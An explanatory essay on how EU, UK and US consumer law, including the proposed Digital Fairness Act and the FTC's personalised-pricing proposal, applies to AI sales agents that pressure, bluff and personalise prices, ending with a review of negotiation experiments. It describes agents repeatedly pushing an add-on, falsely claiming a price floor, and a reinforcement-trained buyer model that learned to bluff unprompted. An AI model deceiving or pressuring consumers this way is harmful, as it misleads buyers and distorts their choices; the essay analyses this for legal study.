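In EU and UK law, a sales practice can be entirely truthful and still be aggressive. The Court of Justice's 2019 ruling in *Orange Polska* concerned a phone company whose couriers brought contracts to customers' homes and waited while they signed. The waiting was not in itself aggressive, provided that customers had been able to study the terms beforehand. But a courier could make it aggressive by warning that anyone who delayed would get a worse deal, or that a refusal could earn the courier a bad assessment at work. Either warning might be true, but the Court's test was whether the pressure forced the consumer's decision.

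Undue influence also requires a position of power over the consumer. A retailer has little power over an anonymous shopper who can buy the same lamp elsewhere. It has more power over a customer who must return a faulty product through the chat, or whose messages have revealed that their only lamp broke the night before an exam. An enforcer might instead call the five requests harassment, which does not require a position of power. The Directive lists persistence as a factor, along with burdensome obstacles to consumers exercising their rights. Either way, the enforcer must show that the practice was likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice.

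If the average consumer were perfectly rational, techniques that depend on cognitive bias would never affect them and so would never be unfair. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, the Court of Justice considered how rational the average consumer is.

Compass, an Italian lender, offered customers personal loans together with insurance unrelated to the loans. The Italian competition authority thought presenting them together could make people believe they had to take the insurance to get the loan. It wanted Compass to leave seven days between signing the two contracts. Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was the fully rational person of economic theory or someone with limited rationality.

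The Court kept the usual description of the average consumer but added that constraints such as cognitive biases may still impair that person's decisions. A trader therefore cannot defend a sales technique by arguing that a sensible buyer has no biases. An enforcer that identifies a bias must still show that, in the particular circumstances, the practice was likely to distort a reasonably careful person's decision.

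The Court also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always aggressive or unfair. The two products could be useful together, and the offer alone does not put pressure on the buyer. But once an authority has established that a particular practice is unfair, it can require a reasonable gap between signing the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well. British courts may take account of the ruling but do not have to follow it.

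An enforcer who relied on *Compass Banca* to challenge the damage plan could cite experiments like Luguri and Strahilevitz's, but sales records from the retailer's own chats would be better evidence. If 8% of customers accepted the plan when the agent asked once and 20% when it asked five times, the retailer could hardly argue that persistence had no effect on a typical customer.

### False urgency and obstruction

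False urgency is much easier to prohibit, because it involves a false statement. The EU and UK already ban falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to make someone decide immediately. In a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping websites, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues found countdown timers on 361 and judged them deceptive on 140, for instance because the offer continued after the timer reached zero.

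After action by the CMA, the British voucher company Wowcher promised in July 2024 to change its use of countdown timers and phrases such as "running out". It also agreed to give about £4 million in credit to customers it had automatically enrolled in a paid membership.

A seller can avoid the bans on false time limits by making its deadlines real. Suppose an AI sales agent offers a lamp for £87 during the chat and £97 afterwards, and the retailer does then charge £97. The statement is true and the shopper needs to know it, but the retailer may have created the deadline only to stop the shopper from checking other shops. Mark Armstrong and Jidong Zhou show in *Search Deterrence* that a seller can profit from offers like this, although sellers may be worse off if they all make them. To challenge such an offer, an enforcer would have to show that the pressure itself was unfair, as in *Orange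 Polska*.

A seller can also obstruct customers without saying anything false. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over its Prime membership, alleging that customers could join in one or two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and 15 options to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

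The FTC could rely on a 2010 statute on online subscriptions instead of the general unfairness test. The statute requires sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, and breaches can lead to civil penalties. A court can easily count the clicks needed to cancel and compare them with the number needed to join. The one-off damage plan falls outside the statute, however hard the agent makes it to say no.

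### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon have more specific rules. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. It would keep the Directive's rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add a chapter on digital fairness. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to agree their positions and may change any part of the proposal.

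The new chapter also covers influencers, subscriptions, video games and features that encourage compulsive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission estimated in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, including lost time.

Article 10 may be the most important provision for sales agents. It would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the wording resembles a ban in the EU's Digital Services Act that applies only to online platforms. Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, including a small shop that sells only its own lamps.

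Any breach of the new chapter would automatically be an unfair practice. An enforcer would still have to show that an interface was likely to deceive, manipulate or distort, so not all of Article 10 would be a per se rule. The true per se rules are in a *blacklist*, an annex of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, it would have 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. A sales agent could use several of the ten in a chat without making a false statement.

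| Proposed banned practice | Possible version in a chat | Does it depend on a false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| False low-stock claim | "Only two left" when the warehouse has 400 | Yes |
| Repeatedly trying to reverse a decision | A fifth offer of the damage plan | No |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Making the shopper reply "I'll risk breaking it" to decline | No |
| Deliberately complicating refusal | Asking three more questions before accepting a no | No |
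| Pre-ticked extras | Adding the plan unless the shopper objects | No |

The false low-stock claim and pre-ticked extras come from Stanciuc (2026). In *Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš describes the ban on presenting refusal as a mistake, and Domínguez de Olazábal describes the other two. The chat versions apply those descriptions, and a court might read the final wording more narrowly. If the ban on repeated requests applies to chats, it would settle the damage plan case without an argument about power, avoidability or bias.

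At present, only the legislature can change the Directive's blacklist. A new power would let the Commission add dark patterns to it through a *delegated act*, which is quicker than passing a new law. This would help if sales agents developed techniques that nobody had thought to ban. But EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, so EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects disputes about how far the Commission can go.

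### Is a conversation an interface?

A chat window would clearly count as an "online interface" under Article 10 if the term has the same meaning as in the Digital Services Act, which defines it as any software, including websites and apps. A definition covering only buttons and page layouts would make Article 10 of limited use against sales agents.

It is less certain whether the interface rule covers the individual sentences an agent writes. A retailer that instructs its agent to ask five times has arguably organised the interface to do so, and one that leaves the agent running arguably operates it that way. The retailer could reply that "interface" means the place where the conversation happens, not each thing the agent writes there. Article 17 of the proposal, on features that encourage compulsive use, gives some support to the wider reading. As Domínguez de Olazábal notes, it lists certain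 AI interactions beside autoplay and endless scrolling, so its drafters seem to have regarded conversational behaviour as part of a service's design.

Even on the narrower reading, the general bans on misleading and aggressive practices would apply to the conversation. The enforcer could not rely on Article 10, or perhaps on the new blacklist entries. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by expressly mentioning conversations.

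### Prices and shopping agents in the proposal

The proposal's price rules are narrower than its design rules. Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they were reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knew with reasonable certainty that the consumer was a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to check whether this was the case. Games would have to show the real-money value of items priced in purchased virtual currency. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) also reports a requirement for clearer pricing when prices for cultural and sporting events change with demand.

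Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), it would apply to independent buyer's agents and to any retailer's own shopping assistant that makes purchases. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts (such as those above a set price) or none. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose earlier.

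An agent that takes commission could therefore never buy sponsored products entirely by itself. It is less clear how the conflict rule would work when a retailer's agent proposes the retailer's own lamp, because the provider and the seller are the same business. An AI sales agent that only quotes prices and persuades, leaving the shopper to place the order, would probably fall outside Article 26 but still have to comply with Article 10.

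Any trader targeting EU consumers would have to follow the regulation, wherever the trader was based. The Commission could investigate some widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force, a short time for redesigning so many websites, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

### Criticisms of the proposal

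*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok argued during the public consultation that existing EU law already deals with these harms. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) makes a milder version of this point, that existing laws already partly cover many of the practices. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), agrees that much deceptive design is already illegal but points out that it has spread anyway, because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. This is a good argument for the blacklist but a weaker one for the general ban in Article 10, which would require a similar assessment.

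Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to update the list of dark patterns but think it should cover the whole blacklist of unfair practices, since new ones also appear offline. They also object to the regulation's title, because it would govern shops and doorstep sales as well as websites. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, is more favourable. He finds that the proposal fits well with existing law, in a collection of expert comments in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), but regrets that its protection against free trials turning into paid subscriptions would not cover trials that cost a token €1.

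Members of the European Parliament have criticised the division between average and vulnerable consumers. Christel Schaldemose argued that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). The experiments support this. The proposal would recognise vulnerability caused by personal circumstances only if they are grave enough to impair judgement. Someone shopping late at night, tired after work, would probably not qualify, although an AI agent might be able to detect the tiredness and use it.

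Before the Commission published its text, both DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and EDRi's *DFA position paper* (2026) called for reversing the burden of proof, so that traders would have to show that their designs were fair. Sellers hold the evidence, as StubHub's experiment with showing fees late in checkout illustrates, and they can easily compare versions of a chat. But it is hard to prove that a design exploits nobody, and small shops that buy a ready-made agent may have no test results to offer.

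### Would the ban catch ordinary persuasion?

Sellers' more basic objection to Article 10 is that persuasion is their job. A salesperson smiles, praises the customer's taste and mentions the best features first. These habits are meant to affect the decision but give the customer little information. If "manipulate" were defined as Sunstein or Klenk defines it, much of this could be unlawful, and a cautious retailer might limit its agent to listing prices.

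The existing Directive offers some protection against this result. Its recitals accept that brands and incentives may legitimately influence consumers without impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the Directive expressly permits exaggerated claims that nobody takes literally. The Commission intends to keep the Directive's substance. The word "otherwise" in Article 10 also helps sellers, because it suggests that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of materially distorting a decision. A court that read it this way would allow the smile and the compliment unless they seriously impaired the customer's judgement.

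That reading would protect ordinary persuasion but leave retailers unsure how much pressure is too much. EDRi's position paper has a more precise test for one kind of pressure: refusing, withdrawing or leaving should not be harder than accepting. The damage plan fails this test because four refusals did not end the matter, though one "yes" would have. Anyone can check this from a record of the chat without deciding what counts as manipulation. The test would not detect a decoy or an agent that plays on a customer's anxiety, since with either, saying no may be just as easy as saying yes.

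## Haggling, bluffing and individual prices

An AI sales agent can also bargain over the price. Legislators wrote the rules on mandatory fees and former prices for sellers who set one price and show it to everyone. In a negotiation, the price is whatever the two sides agree on, and each has a reason to hide what it would accept.

### One negotiation in numbers

Suppose a retailer lets its agent accept any offer of 800 or more for a sofa, and the buyer would pay up to 1,000. These are their reservation prices, and neither side knows the other's. Both gain from a sale at any price between 800 and 1,000, so they are bargaining over how to split the difference of 200.

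The agent opens at 1,200 and the buyer at 600. If they make equal concessions, they meet at 900 and gain 100 each. If the agent had opened at 1,000, equal concessions would have led to a price of 800, and the buyer would have gained the full 200.

The opening demand can therefore be worth a lot to the retailer, but reference-price law does not cover it. "My price is 1,200" is an offer, not a claim about what the sofa used to cost or what other shops charge. The number may still anchor the buyer just as "was 1,200" would.

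This changes if the agent later describes its concession as a saving, because "I've taken 250 off for you" turns 1,200 into a reference price. The retailer would struggle to show that it genuinely offered the sofa at a price it never expected to get and that its agent quoted to one buyer for two minutes.

The table classifies five things the agent might say, assuming that most buyers pay about 900.

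| Statement | Factual claim? | Material? | Probable treatment in the US | Probable treatment in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My price is 1,200" | No, it is an offer | Yes, but nothing is false | Lawful | Lawful if 1,200 is the total price |
| "It normally sells for 1,200" | Yes, about past sales | Yes | Deceptive | Misleading action |
| "Others paid 1,100 this week" | Yes, about particular sales | Yes | Deceptive if false; unsettled if true but untypical | Misleading if false; unsettled if true but untypical |
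| "I cannot go below 950" | Yes, if taken literally | Yes, if buyers believe it | Unsettled | Unsettled, though UK wording is wider |
| "This is a special price for you" | Yes, by implication | Yes | Deceptive if others pay the same or less | Misleading if there is no real advantage |

The offer of 1,200 is safest where buyers know they can bargain. On an ordinary shopping site, someone willing to pay 1,300 may accept it at once, unaware that most people pay 900. Consumer law doesn't generally require a seller to reveal its lowest price, so the seller probably doesn't break the law by not mentioning that buyers can bargain, but it would be making a false statement if it said that everyone pays 1,200.

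"Others paid 1,100 this week" could be true if two buyers paid that price, even if eight others paid 900. The FTC cites *P. Lorillard Co. v. FTC* (1950), in which an appeals court called telling "less than the whole truth" a well-known method of deception. EU and UK law reach a similar result by banning deceptive overall presentation. The retailer could answer that buyers know sellers choose favourable examples.

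The US Supreme Court dealt with a pitch similar to the "special price" in 1937. In *FTC v. Standard Education Society*, encyclopaedia sellers had falsely told customers that they were specially selected to receive free books and would pay a reduced price for an updating service. If the agent calls 950 a special price when most people pay 900, the buyer has much the same complaint.

### Is a bluff about the lowest price a lie?

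The agent's "I cannot go below 950" is untrue, because the retailer has authorised it to accept 800. If the buyer believes it, the sofa sells for 950 instead of 900. But a buyer whose limit is 930 would leave, although a sale at 900 would have suited both sides. The retailer makes 150 on a sale at 950 and 100 on a sale at 900, so if the agent never retreats from its bluff, the bluff raises the retailer's average profit as long as fewer than one buyer in three leaves because of it.

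The classic defence of bluffing is a 1968 essay by the American business writer Albert Carr, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* It compares business to poker, in which nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing. On this view, a false statement isn't wrong when everyone understands that the speaker need not tell the truth. The buyer may well be bluffing too, for example by calling 850 an absolute limit. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues more narrowly that speakers lie only when they guarantee that a statement is true, and that experienced bargainers don't guarantee what they say about their bottom line.

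Both defences depend on what the listener expects. If every buyer ignored the agent's "cannot", it would have no effect on prices. So an agent that has learned from sales data to use the phrase probably does so because some buyers believe it. But the phrase might instead work by showing that the agent is ready to end the talks, which could be true.

Consumers also have good reason to take "I can't go lower" more literally from software than from a car dealer, who often means "I won't". Software does have fixed limits, so a shopper can reasonably think that the system blocks any price below 950. The shopper may have haggled only a few times, while the agent has been trained on thousands of negotiations. In Carr's poker game, neither player has that sort of advantage, and both know they are playing.

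A retailer can keep its reservation price secret without lying. Its AI agent could say "my offer is 950", or decline to discuss its limit. If the agent declined only when it had room to lower the price, buyers would soon learn what the refusal meant, so it would also have to decline when it had none.

### Contract law and professional rules

American contract law leaves some room for bluffing. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a buyer can undo a contract because of a misrepresentation only if the buyer was justified in relying on it. Buyers are not justified in relying on a false statement of intention if such a statement is consistent with reasonable standards of dealing. This rule protects an agent that bluffs "I won't go below 950", which states an intention, better than one that bluffs "I can't go below 950",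 which is a claim about its authority.

Courts are less tolerant of invented facts about other people. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord for allegedly inventing a rival's offer of a higher rent. The statement "Others paid 1,100 this week" is closer to the landlord's alleged claim than to a bluff about the seller's own limit.

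English law protects bluffing less clearly. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors misstated what they planned to do with borrowed money, and the court held that a false statement of one's own intentions can count as a false statement of fact. The buyer must still show that the statement induced the contract.

The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to someone on the other side. But according to the official comment, negotiators by convention do not ordinarily treat statements about an acceptable settlement as statements of material fact. This helps a retailer only by analogy, because lawyers mostly negotiate with other lawyers, who know the convention, and the rule concerns professional discipline, not sales to consumers.

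Under consumer law, whether a bluff about the retailer's lowest acceptable price is misleading would depend on how a reasonable or average consumer understands it. The FTC would start by presuming, as it usually does, that an express claim is material. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists the subjects on which false information can be misleading, including the price, how the trader calculates it and any specific price advantage. A retailer could argue that this list doesn't cover its lowest acceptable price. That argument would probably fail in Britain, where the DMCC Act covers any matter relevant to a consumer's decision.

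An enforcer would therefore have a reasonable case against an agent that falsely says it "cannot" go lower on an ordinary shopping site, and a much weaker one on a site that invites people to haggle. A retailer might try to make the statement true by setting the agent's limit at 950 and referring lower bids to a manager who can accept 800. The statement would then be accurate, but a buyer who was never told about the manager could still be misled about what the retailer would accept.

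### Former prices when every buyer pays a different amount

A claim about a former price is also harder to check if buyers paid different prices. Suppose that for 30 days the agent first quotes every buyer 1,200, and it sells ten sofas: one at 1,200, three at 1,000, four at 900 and two at 850. The retailer then advertises "was 1,200, now 900".

Anyone could have bought the sofa for 1,200 on any of those days, so the claim meets a test that counts only offers, such as New Jersey's requirement of 28 days out of 90. The claim is much weaker under a test that counts sales, because only one buyer in ten paid 1,200 and the average price was 950. Those figures would make "Normally sells for 1,200" plainly false. Under the FTC's Guides, the outcome would depend on the retailer's good faith, and an opening price that the retailer expects buyers to bargain down is poor evidence of it.

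Under the EU's 30-day rule, the prior price depends on whether negotiated prices count as prices the trader applied. If they do, the prior price is 850 and the retailer has no reduction to announce. If only the general price counts, the prior price is 1,200 and the retailer can advertise a 25% cut.

The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the rule excludes genuinely individual reductions, such as a birthday voucher or a cut that the trader first proposes at the moment of purchase. A concession that an agent makes during a chat would probably qualify for this exclusion. An offer of "10% off, just for you" made to every visitor would not, because the reduction is general. The guidance does not bind courts, and the ban on misleading practices applies whether or not a reduction is excluded.

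It would be consistent to ignore individual discounts when calculating the prior price too. But a retailer could then keep a nominal price of 1,200 that hardly anyone paid, and periodically advertise cuts from it. If individual discounts did count, one large discount to a persistent buyer would limit the price cuts the shop could advertise for a month.

The agent could instead compare today's quote with an earlier one it gave the same buyer: "Yesterday I offered you this for 1,000, and today I can do 900." That may be accurate, but if the retailer raised yesterday's quote to make today's look generous, it would be repeating the trick of John Doe, the FTC's fictional pen seller, on a single customer.

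Since 2022, EU law has required traders selling online to tell consumers if they personalised the price through automated decision-making. They do not have to explain how they did so or what data they used. Britain has not adopted this duty.

### The FTC's proposed policy on personalised prices

The FTC wants American sellers to disclose more than that. It proposed its policy statement on personalised pricing on 19 August 2026, by two votes to none. The FTC reasons that shoppers in most markets reasonably expect to see the same price as anyone else at the same place and time, and that this expectation affects where they shop and whether they compare prices. A seller that personalises a price without saying so may therefore omit a material fact, because a shopper who knew might browse privately, go elsewhere or not buy.

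A seller can also deceive people about why it chose a price. In the FTC's example, a shopper thinks a price is a reward for past purchases, but it is a higher price based on the shopper's disposable income. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch the cleanest deception claim in the FTC's statement, and advises retailers to check their promotional language against what their pricing algorithm does.

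Where shoppers expect a common price, the FTC wants sellers to disclose clearly and conspicuously:

- that the price is personalised;
- the basis for personalising it;
- the types of data used.

Telling a buyer that a price is "specially selected" would probably be misleading because it omits how the seller set the price. A seller would probably satisfy the FTC by explaining, accurately and completely, that it estimated the buyer's willingness to pay from earlier purchases on the same account. For the sofa, the agent would have to say something like "I set this at 950 because your past orders suggest you would pay it". Most sales managers would dislike this disclosure, but the buyer would learn from it that the price may be negotiable.

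Besides the traveller going to a funeral, the FTC's examples include a grocery chain that charges a household more for milk because several children live there, and a retailer that charges a recent crime victim more for security cameras. In another two examples, a food delivery company charges more to people who seem unable to leave home, and a ride company raises the fare for someone with a medical emergency or without a rival's app. In the last example, a retailer's website charges more because the shopper is already in its shop or car park. Most of these buyers have an urgent need or little chance to look elsewhere, and a seller would like to know that in a negotiation.

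The FTC accepts that Congress has not authorised it to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. Its proposed statement excludes price changes caused by supply and demand, and products whose prices necessarily depend on the customer, such as insurance and credit. The statement would bind nobody, and the FTC would still have to prove a breach of an existing law in each case. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) is critical of the proposal but considers it more modest than the FTC's previous approach, which could have led to a federal regulation.

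Full disclosure does not guarantee that a price is lawful, since the price might still be unfair. The law firm Steptoe (2026) also infers that the FTC may regard the use of personal data to set a subscription price as a material term, which the seller would have to disclose before taking payment details.

None of the FTC's examples involves haggling. Someone who knowingly bargains does not expect everyone to pay the same, so the first step of the FTC's argument is weaker here. But a buyer who expects the seller to respond to offers may not expect it to consult their browsing history. An agent that holds out for 950 because the buyer countered at 850 is bargaining in the ordinary way. If it holds out because purchase records suggest the buyer would pay up to 1,000, the buyer has a better argument that it should have disclosed its use of those records. Relying on a remark in the chat, such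 as "I need it by Friday", falls between these two cases.

### After the comment period

Comments on the FTC's proposal closed on 25 September, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. By then, the House Oversight Committee (2026), which had opened its own inquiry, had praised the proposal and asked for a staff briefing. The trade group NetChoice wanted the FTC to withdraw it, arguing that the agency lacked evidence of a widespread problem (MediaPost, *NetChoice To FTC*, 2026).

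The FTC acknowledges that nobody knows well how much businesses use personalised pricing. It interprets the limited economic research as showing that such pricing probably raises profits, helps some consumers and hurts others. In a paper the FTC cites, Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou find that consumers can do worse when only some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can.

On 28 October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine large airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to hand over detailed information for a study of personalised pricing. Their answers should show whether NetChoice is right about those industries, but not about shops that use AI sales agents.

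A final FTC policy statement could also matter in state cases that buyers bring themselves. Many state consumer laws refer to Section 5 of the FTC Act to define unfair and deceptive practices (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*).

### State laws on personalised pricing

Several states have acted without waiting for the FTC. The table draws on Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) and, for New York City, Kim's *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (2026).

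| Place | Status | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | In force since 10 November 2025 | Sellers must state that an algorithm set the price using the buyer's personal data |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Legislature passed it on 4 June 2026 | General ban, with exceptions for some discounts |
| New York City | Council passed it on 12 November 2026 | Ban online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction |
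| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to raise a consumer's price for untaxed food |
| Connecticut | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | Ban for retailers and delivery services; other online sellers must generally disclose increases |
| New Jersey | Takes effect on 1 August 2027 | Ban for groceries and household goods, whether the price goes up or down |

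New York's One Fair Price Act would forbid using personal data to set a *reference price* as well as the price the consumer pays. For example, a retailer could not use shoppers' data to choose the comparison likely to persuade each of them, showing one "was 1,200" and another "was 1,000" beside the same sofa. A business that broke the law could have to pay up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $20,000 for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), and it would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

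New Jersey's law lets buyers sue for triple damages. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how a court would measure the buyer's loss, a difficulty that also arises with false discounts.

Most of these laws restrict discounts less than increases, but whether a price counts as a discount or an increase depends on the starting price. A retailer that normally charges 900 and uses personal data to charge one buyer 950 has raised the price. If it calls 1,200 its normal price, it can charge the same buyer 950 and call that a discount of 250. A regulator then has to decide whether 1,200 was genuine, which is the same problem that former-price claims raise.

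Legislators have tried to close this gap by attaching conditions. In New Jersey, a discount must have public eligibility criteria that the seller applies uniformly. Connecticut exempts discounts meant to attract or keep a customer, but the retailer must prominently post the discounted price and its terms. Either condition would be hard to meet with an agent that negotiates a different discount in each conversation. If the agent's offers depend on personal data, a Connecticut retailer may have to stop it from haggling or limit it to discounts the retailer has already published.

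### Objections to disclosure as a remedy

Consumer groups think requiring sellers to disclose personalised pricing is not enough. In a joint comment to the FTC, the privacy group EPIC and four other organisations argued that disclosure does not lower the price, return the data or give people a realistic way to act on what they learn. They want the FTC to consider banning personalised pricing by rule. Truth in Advertising makes the same point about disclosure in the title of *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026).

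Their argument is strongest for buyers without alternatives. Someone on the way to hospital gains little from learning why the fare is high. The sofa buyer can use the information to check another shop or bargain harder, and the saving may be worth the effort. But if every retailer personalised its prices, a buyer who went elsewhere would only get another individual quote.

Buyers can't tell from New York's fixed disclosure whether they are paying more or less than other people. Connecticut's is clearer because sellers must say that they *increased* the price. The FTC's version would be more informative than either, but InfoLawGroup warns that the data may vary by product or person, and that a full description could alarm customers. A disclosure that alarms customers isn't necessarily defective if most people would be troubled to learn how the seller uses the data.

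Retailers have also challenged mandatory disclosure as compelled speech under the First Amendment. A federal judge dismissed the National Retail Federation's case against New York's law on 8 October 2025 (Berg, 2025, *Retailers Lose Bid To Ax NY Algorithmic Pricing Law*). According to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* (2025), the judge asked whether the disclosure was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The case then went to a federal appeals court. Washington Legal Foundation's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) argues that the judge applied the wrong standard and that New York never showed any public harm, while EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending the law. The FTC's longer disclosures could face a similar challenge, though the FTC would have to show in each case that silence was deceptive or unfair.

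Bans have drawbacks as well. Uber told Kim that New York City's ban would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers, because Uber Eats lets them offer discounts based on searches and past orders. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, replied that the law would not affect discounts. A ban on using personal data also would not stop the agent from haggling. It could still open at 1,200 with everyone, concede slowly and give the lowest price to whoever argued longest.

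## How AI agents behave when they sell and bargain

The rules on bluffs and opening prices matter more if AI agents use these tactics. Since 2025 researchers have run thousands of simulated sales, mostly with language models on both sides, to test whether AI sellers open with high prices, whether AI buyers then pay more, and whether AI sellers make false claims about prices. The answers can differ because a seller can open high without lying, and a buyer's agent may ignore a lie about last week's price.

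### How AI sellers open

AI sellers start high when told to, and they gain from it. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over 161 items from online classified ads in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* Each seller had a target price, and in some runs the researchers also told it to begin by asking for more. One seller with a target of $2,550 for an apartment opened at $2,550 without that instruction and at $2,750 with it. A retailer can evidently get an agent to open with a high anchor price by adding one line of text, but these runs don't show how often agents do so unprompted.

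Without such an instruction, AI sellers can be surprisingly weak. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave four small OpenAI models a house-sale negotiation that people had done in an earlier study. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would take $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations.

People made offers close to $230,000, the midpoint, and usually settled there. The AI buyers' offers centred on $225,000, the seller's secret minimum. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed that minimum early, against their instructions, and two of the models typically sold at exactly $225,000. In a second set of runs, the researchers varied which side was short of time or had a better alternative. The models mostly ignored these differences, and some sellers in a weak position still opened at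 $235,000.

An agent can also discover extreme openings by itself. The clearest example is a buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained against a fixed AI seller on 802 products. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many responses and a score makes the successful ones more likely in future. Where a deal could suit both sides, the score for reaching one was

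reward = (B − P) / (B − C)

Here B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the price they agree on. If the budget is 1,000 and the cost is 800, a buyer who pays 900 scores 0.5 and one who pays 820 scores 0.9. A buyer who reaches no deal scores 0, and one who offers more than the budget loses a full point.

The buyer first offered almost its whole budget. Over the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower, and by round 20 its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away. It then raised them a little, and more negotiations ended in deals. From round 30 it lowered its opening offers again but argued better, and it reached a deal in about 90% of the negotiations where one was possible.

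In one test, a model acting as the buyer had $56 to spend on a product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and went up to $56 on its next turn. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25, and got the product for $30 after telling the seller, "I can go no higher," even though it could have gone to $56. The reward did not specify bluffing or low opening offers. The sofa agent bluffed in a similar way about its lowest price.

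The trained buyer scored 0.77 on average, against 0.40 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. Facing GPT-5.4 as the seller, it still scored 0.41 to GPT-5.4's 0.18, though it closed fewer deals. Liu and colleagues did not train a seller, but a retailer that scored its agent on the seller's version of this reward would give it the same reason to open with a high price and overstate the lowest price it would accept.

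### Whether a high opening costs AI buyers money

Takenami and colleagues ran 322 negotiations in each condition, with the same model on both sides. They scored buyers 1 for paying their target price and 0 for paying the most they should accept. They calculated that maximum for scoring and never gave it to the models, so a buyer with a negative score made a bad deal but did not disobey an instruction.

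| Model | Ordinary seller | Seller told to open high | Same, with buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

For the apartment, the final price rose from $2,150 to $2,450, a drop of about 0.42 on this scale. Warning the buyer about the tactic helped all four models, but none recovered fully. The researchers did not test the warning with an ordinary seller, so it may simply have made buyers bargain harder in general.

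Buyer agents running on GPT-4o rated the negotiation slightly better when the seller had opened with a high price, perhaps because they had won a bigger concession. It is unclear what such ratings mean for a language model, but a shopper should not rely on a buyer agent's own view of whether it got a good deal.

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) changed only the opening price. In their test environment, AgoraBench, the seller of a camera opened at either $520 or $550.

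| Buyer | Average price after $520 | Average price after $550 | Average price when the buyer made the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $432.10 | $444.60 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $455.40 | $470.20 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $476.00 | $481.40 | $485.60 |

The extra $30 raised the final price by between $5 and $15, so the shopper pays more whether or not the number distorted the AI buyer's judgement. It may not have, because equal concessions by buyer and seller would alone add $15, close to the result for two of the three buyers. To isolate anchoring, an experiment would need to show AI buyers a number that plainly carried no information, as the wheel of fortune did for people.

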